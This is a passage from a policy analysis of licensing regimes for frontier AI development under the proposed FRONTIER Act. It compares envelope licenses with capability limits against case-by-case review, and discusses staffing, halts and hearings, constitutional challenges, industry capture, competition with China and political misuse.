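To oversee five developers, a regulator would need about 110 people under envelope licenses and only 50 under the strictest form of case-by-case review, which needs fewer because it prevents most versions from existing. Envelope licenses need the fewest people per version, but that advantage disappears if the regulator needs 26 testers per developer instead of 12, and the number of testers is a guess. A government would find it hard to fill even 110 posts because it pays far less than AI companies do.

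The agency also needs better access than outside evaluators have had. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and let the government see their full reports. But verifiers would have to report only every six months, during which Tarn could produce 13 versions. They would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities invalidate an earlier conclusion, but this helps only if someone is testing between the regular reports.

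Under the bill, an organization that wants to become a verifier must explain how its tests will keep pace with the technology, and it loses its license if its methods become obsolete. An agency could usefully hold its own test sets to the same standard.

The government would have 180 days to write the first rules, and the largest developers would have another year after the first verifier got its license before they had to hire one. If every step took the full time allowed, setting up the system would take about 18 months, long enough for 39 versions at one every 14 days. Later changes to the bill's thresholds could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. A narrow capability limit may last only seven weeks, so Congress should let the agency write limits into each license instead of into general regulations.

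Existing administrative law would weaken expiry dates on AI development licenses. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a company applies for renewal on time, its old license for a continuing activity normally stays in force until the agency decides. A slow agency would therefore extend an outdated capability limit unless Congress wrote an exception.

### How a developer could contest a halt

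An automatic halt takes effect before the developer has had a hearing. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days because his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension, since the state had good reason to rely on the test, but found the procedure unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. An automatic AI halt would probably also need to be based on a reliable test and followed by a prompt hearing.

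Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to request a hearing after a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the evidence and prove that it is adequate, but may choose the hearing officer. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and courts may review it only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, no court decides whether the evidence justified it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.

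An envelope license could offer a faster hearing because the question is narrower. Tarn and the regulator would disagree about whether version 3 scores above 40, which took five days to settle with the larger test in the earlier example. A second evaluator could repeat the test, and an independent judge could rule within two weeks. Deciding whether to raise the limit is much harder, and a court could do little more than check that the regulator had considered the evidence and given reasons.

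### Constitutional limits

Congress has required licenses for private research before. For example, even a university needs a federal license to operate a small research reactor. Its power to license AI development is less certain because courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and the US Constitution rarely allows the government to require a license to speak.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down a rule that required a license to export encryption source code. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadlines. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a challenger to AI licensing would probably use the same arguments. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program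 that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

A limit on a model's ability to break into networks targets what the model does. Training and internal use also look more like conduct than publicly releasing a model's files does. A license for development should therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on open release. A halt on development that also stopped researchers from publishing their methods would be much harder to defend.

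If courts treated AI development as speech, an envelope license would have an advantage over case-by-case review. The Supreme Court has demanded "narrow, objective, and definite standards" when officials license speech, and a score of 40 on a fixed test is more definite than an official's opinion that a model is safe. Above the limit, the advantage largely disappears because the regulator must also use judgment.

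Congress would also need to tell the agency how to choose the limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad grant of power because the law gave the agency enough guidance. It also allowed a private organization to help the agency, because the agency kept control of the decisions. A law that let a private evaluator's score alone stop a company's work would be harder to defend in court. The agency could avoid this problem by employing the testers itself or formally adopting each result within a day.

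Developers might also demand compensation for a halt. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property requiring compensation. A 90-day halt should carry less legal risk than that ban, but an indefinite one would probably lead to a lawsuit.

### Capture by large companies

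Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation combines two worries, that licensing will be too expensive for new companies and that large companies will write the rules.

Cost is a bigger problem under case-by-case review. A newcomer with weak models would need as many reviews as a frontier developer, but with an envelope license it could work for years without reaching the limit. Exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act largely does, also lowers the cost of entry but could exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

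Industry influence is a bigger problem for licenses with pre-approved limits than for case-by-case review. A limit set too high permits every model below it, at every company, whereas a reviewer who is too friendly to a company may approve one unsafe model. Developers also know the most about the tests, and they employ many of the people an agency would want to hire. The FRONTIER Act adds to their influence by letting each developer choose its own verifier. The agency should assign verifiers and publish its reasons for each limit.

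State law could be a backstop if the federal limit were too loose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor", with states free to go further in most areas, and agrees with him. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states, with no expiry date, from imposing new audit or approval requirements on developers. That would be a bad match for an envelope license, because a mistaken limit would then apply to the whole country.

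Amodei argues that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. This is particularly important for a license with a pre-approved capability limit, because a developer will say that the government approved everything below the limit in advance. The license should state that staying within the limit is no defense against a negligence claim.

### Losing ground to China

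Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. If he is right about the lead, the country could delay somewhat and still be ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei makes a similar argument and adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills to do this, including one on chip security.

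The objection is stronger against case-by-case review, which would cut Tarn's output from 26 versions a year to 3.5 even while its models were harmless. An envelope license delays a developer only when it reaches the limit, but that delay could be long. The AI Futures Project thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A 90-day halt would use up at most a quarter of that lead, but a regulator that refused to raise the limit for a year could lose all of it.

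Casar says that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the government to seek such an agreement. Two countries might agree more easily on a measured capability limit than on case-by-case review, because each could check a score without trusting the other's officials. But each would still need access to the other's unreleased models, which neither is likely to grant soon.

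### Use against a disfavored company

A government could use either system to punish a company it disliked. Case-by-case review offers more opportunities, because an official can delay any model by asking for more evidence. Under a license with pre-approved limits, the official has to wait until a model crosses a limit or interfere with a test. But once a company has halted development after crossing a limit, it depends on the regulator's goodwill to continue, and the most advanced company will usually reach that position first.

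The FRONTIER Act has some useful protections. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of any emergency order and cannot repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. A company can also sue if an official tries to restrict its model for the same reason by another route. But the Secretary must publish only final orders, so the public might never hear of a 45-day halt. The Secretary must also consult the department's senior AI official but may overrule that person's advice to halt a model or leave it alone.

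A license with pre-approved capability limits should require the regulator to announce every halt when it begins and to give every company the same tests. Publishing the scores, but not the test questions, would let outsiders see whether the regulator had halted one company that scored 41 but taken no action against another that scored 45.
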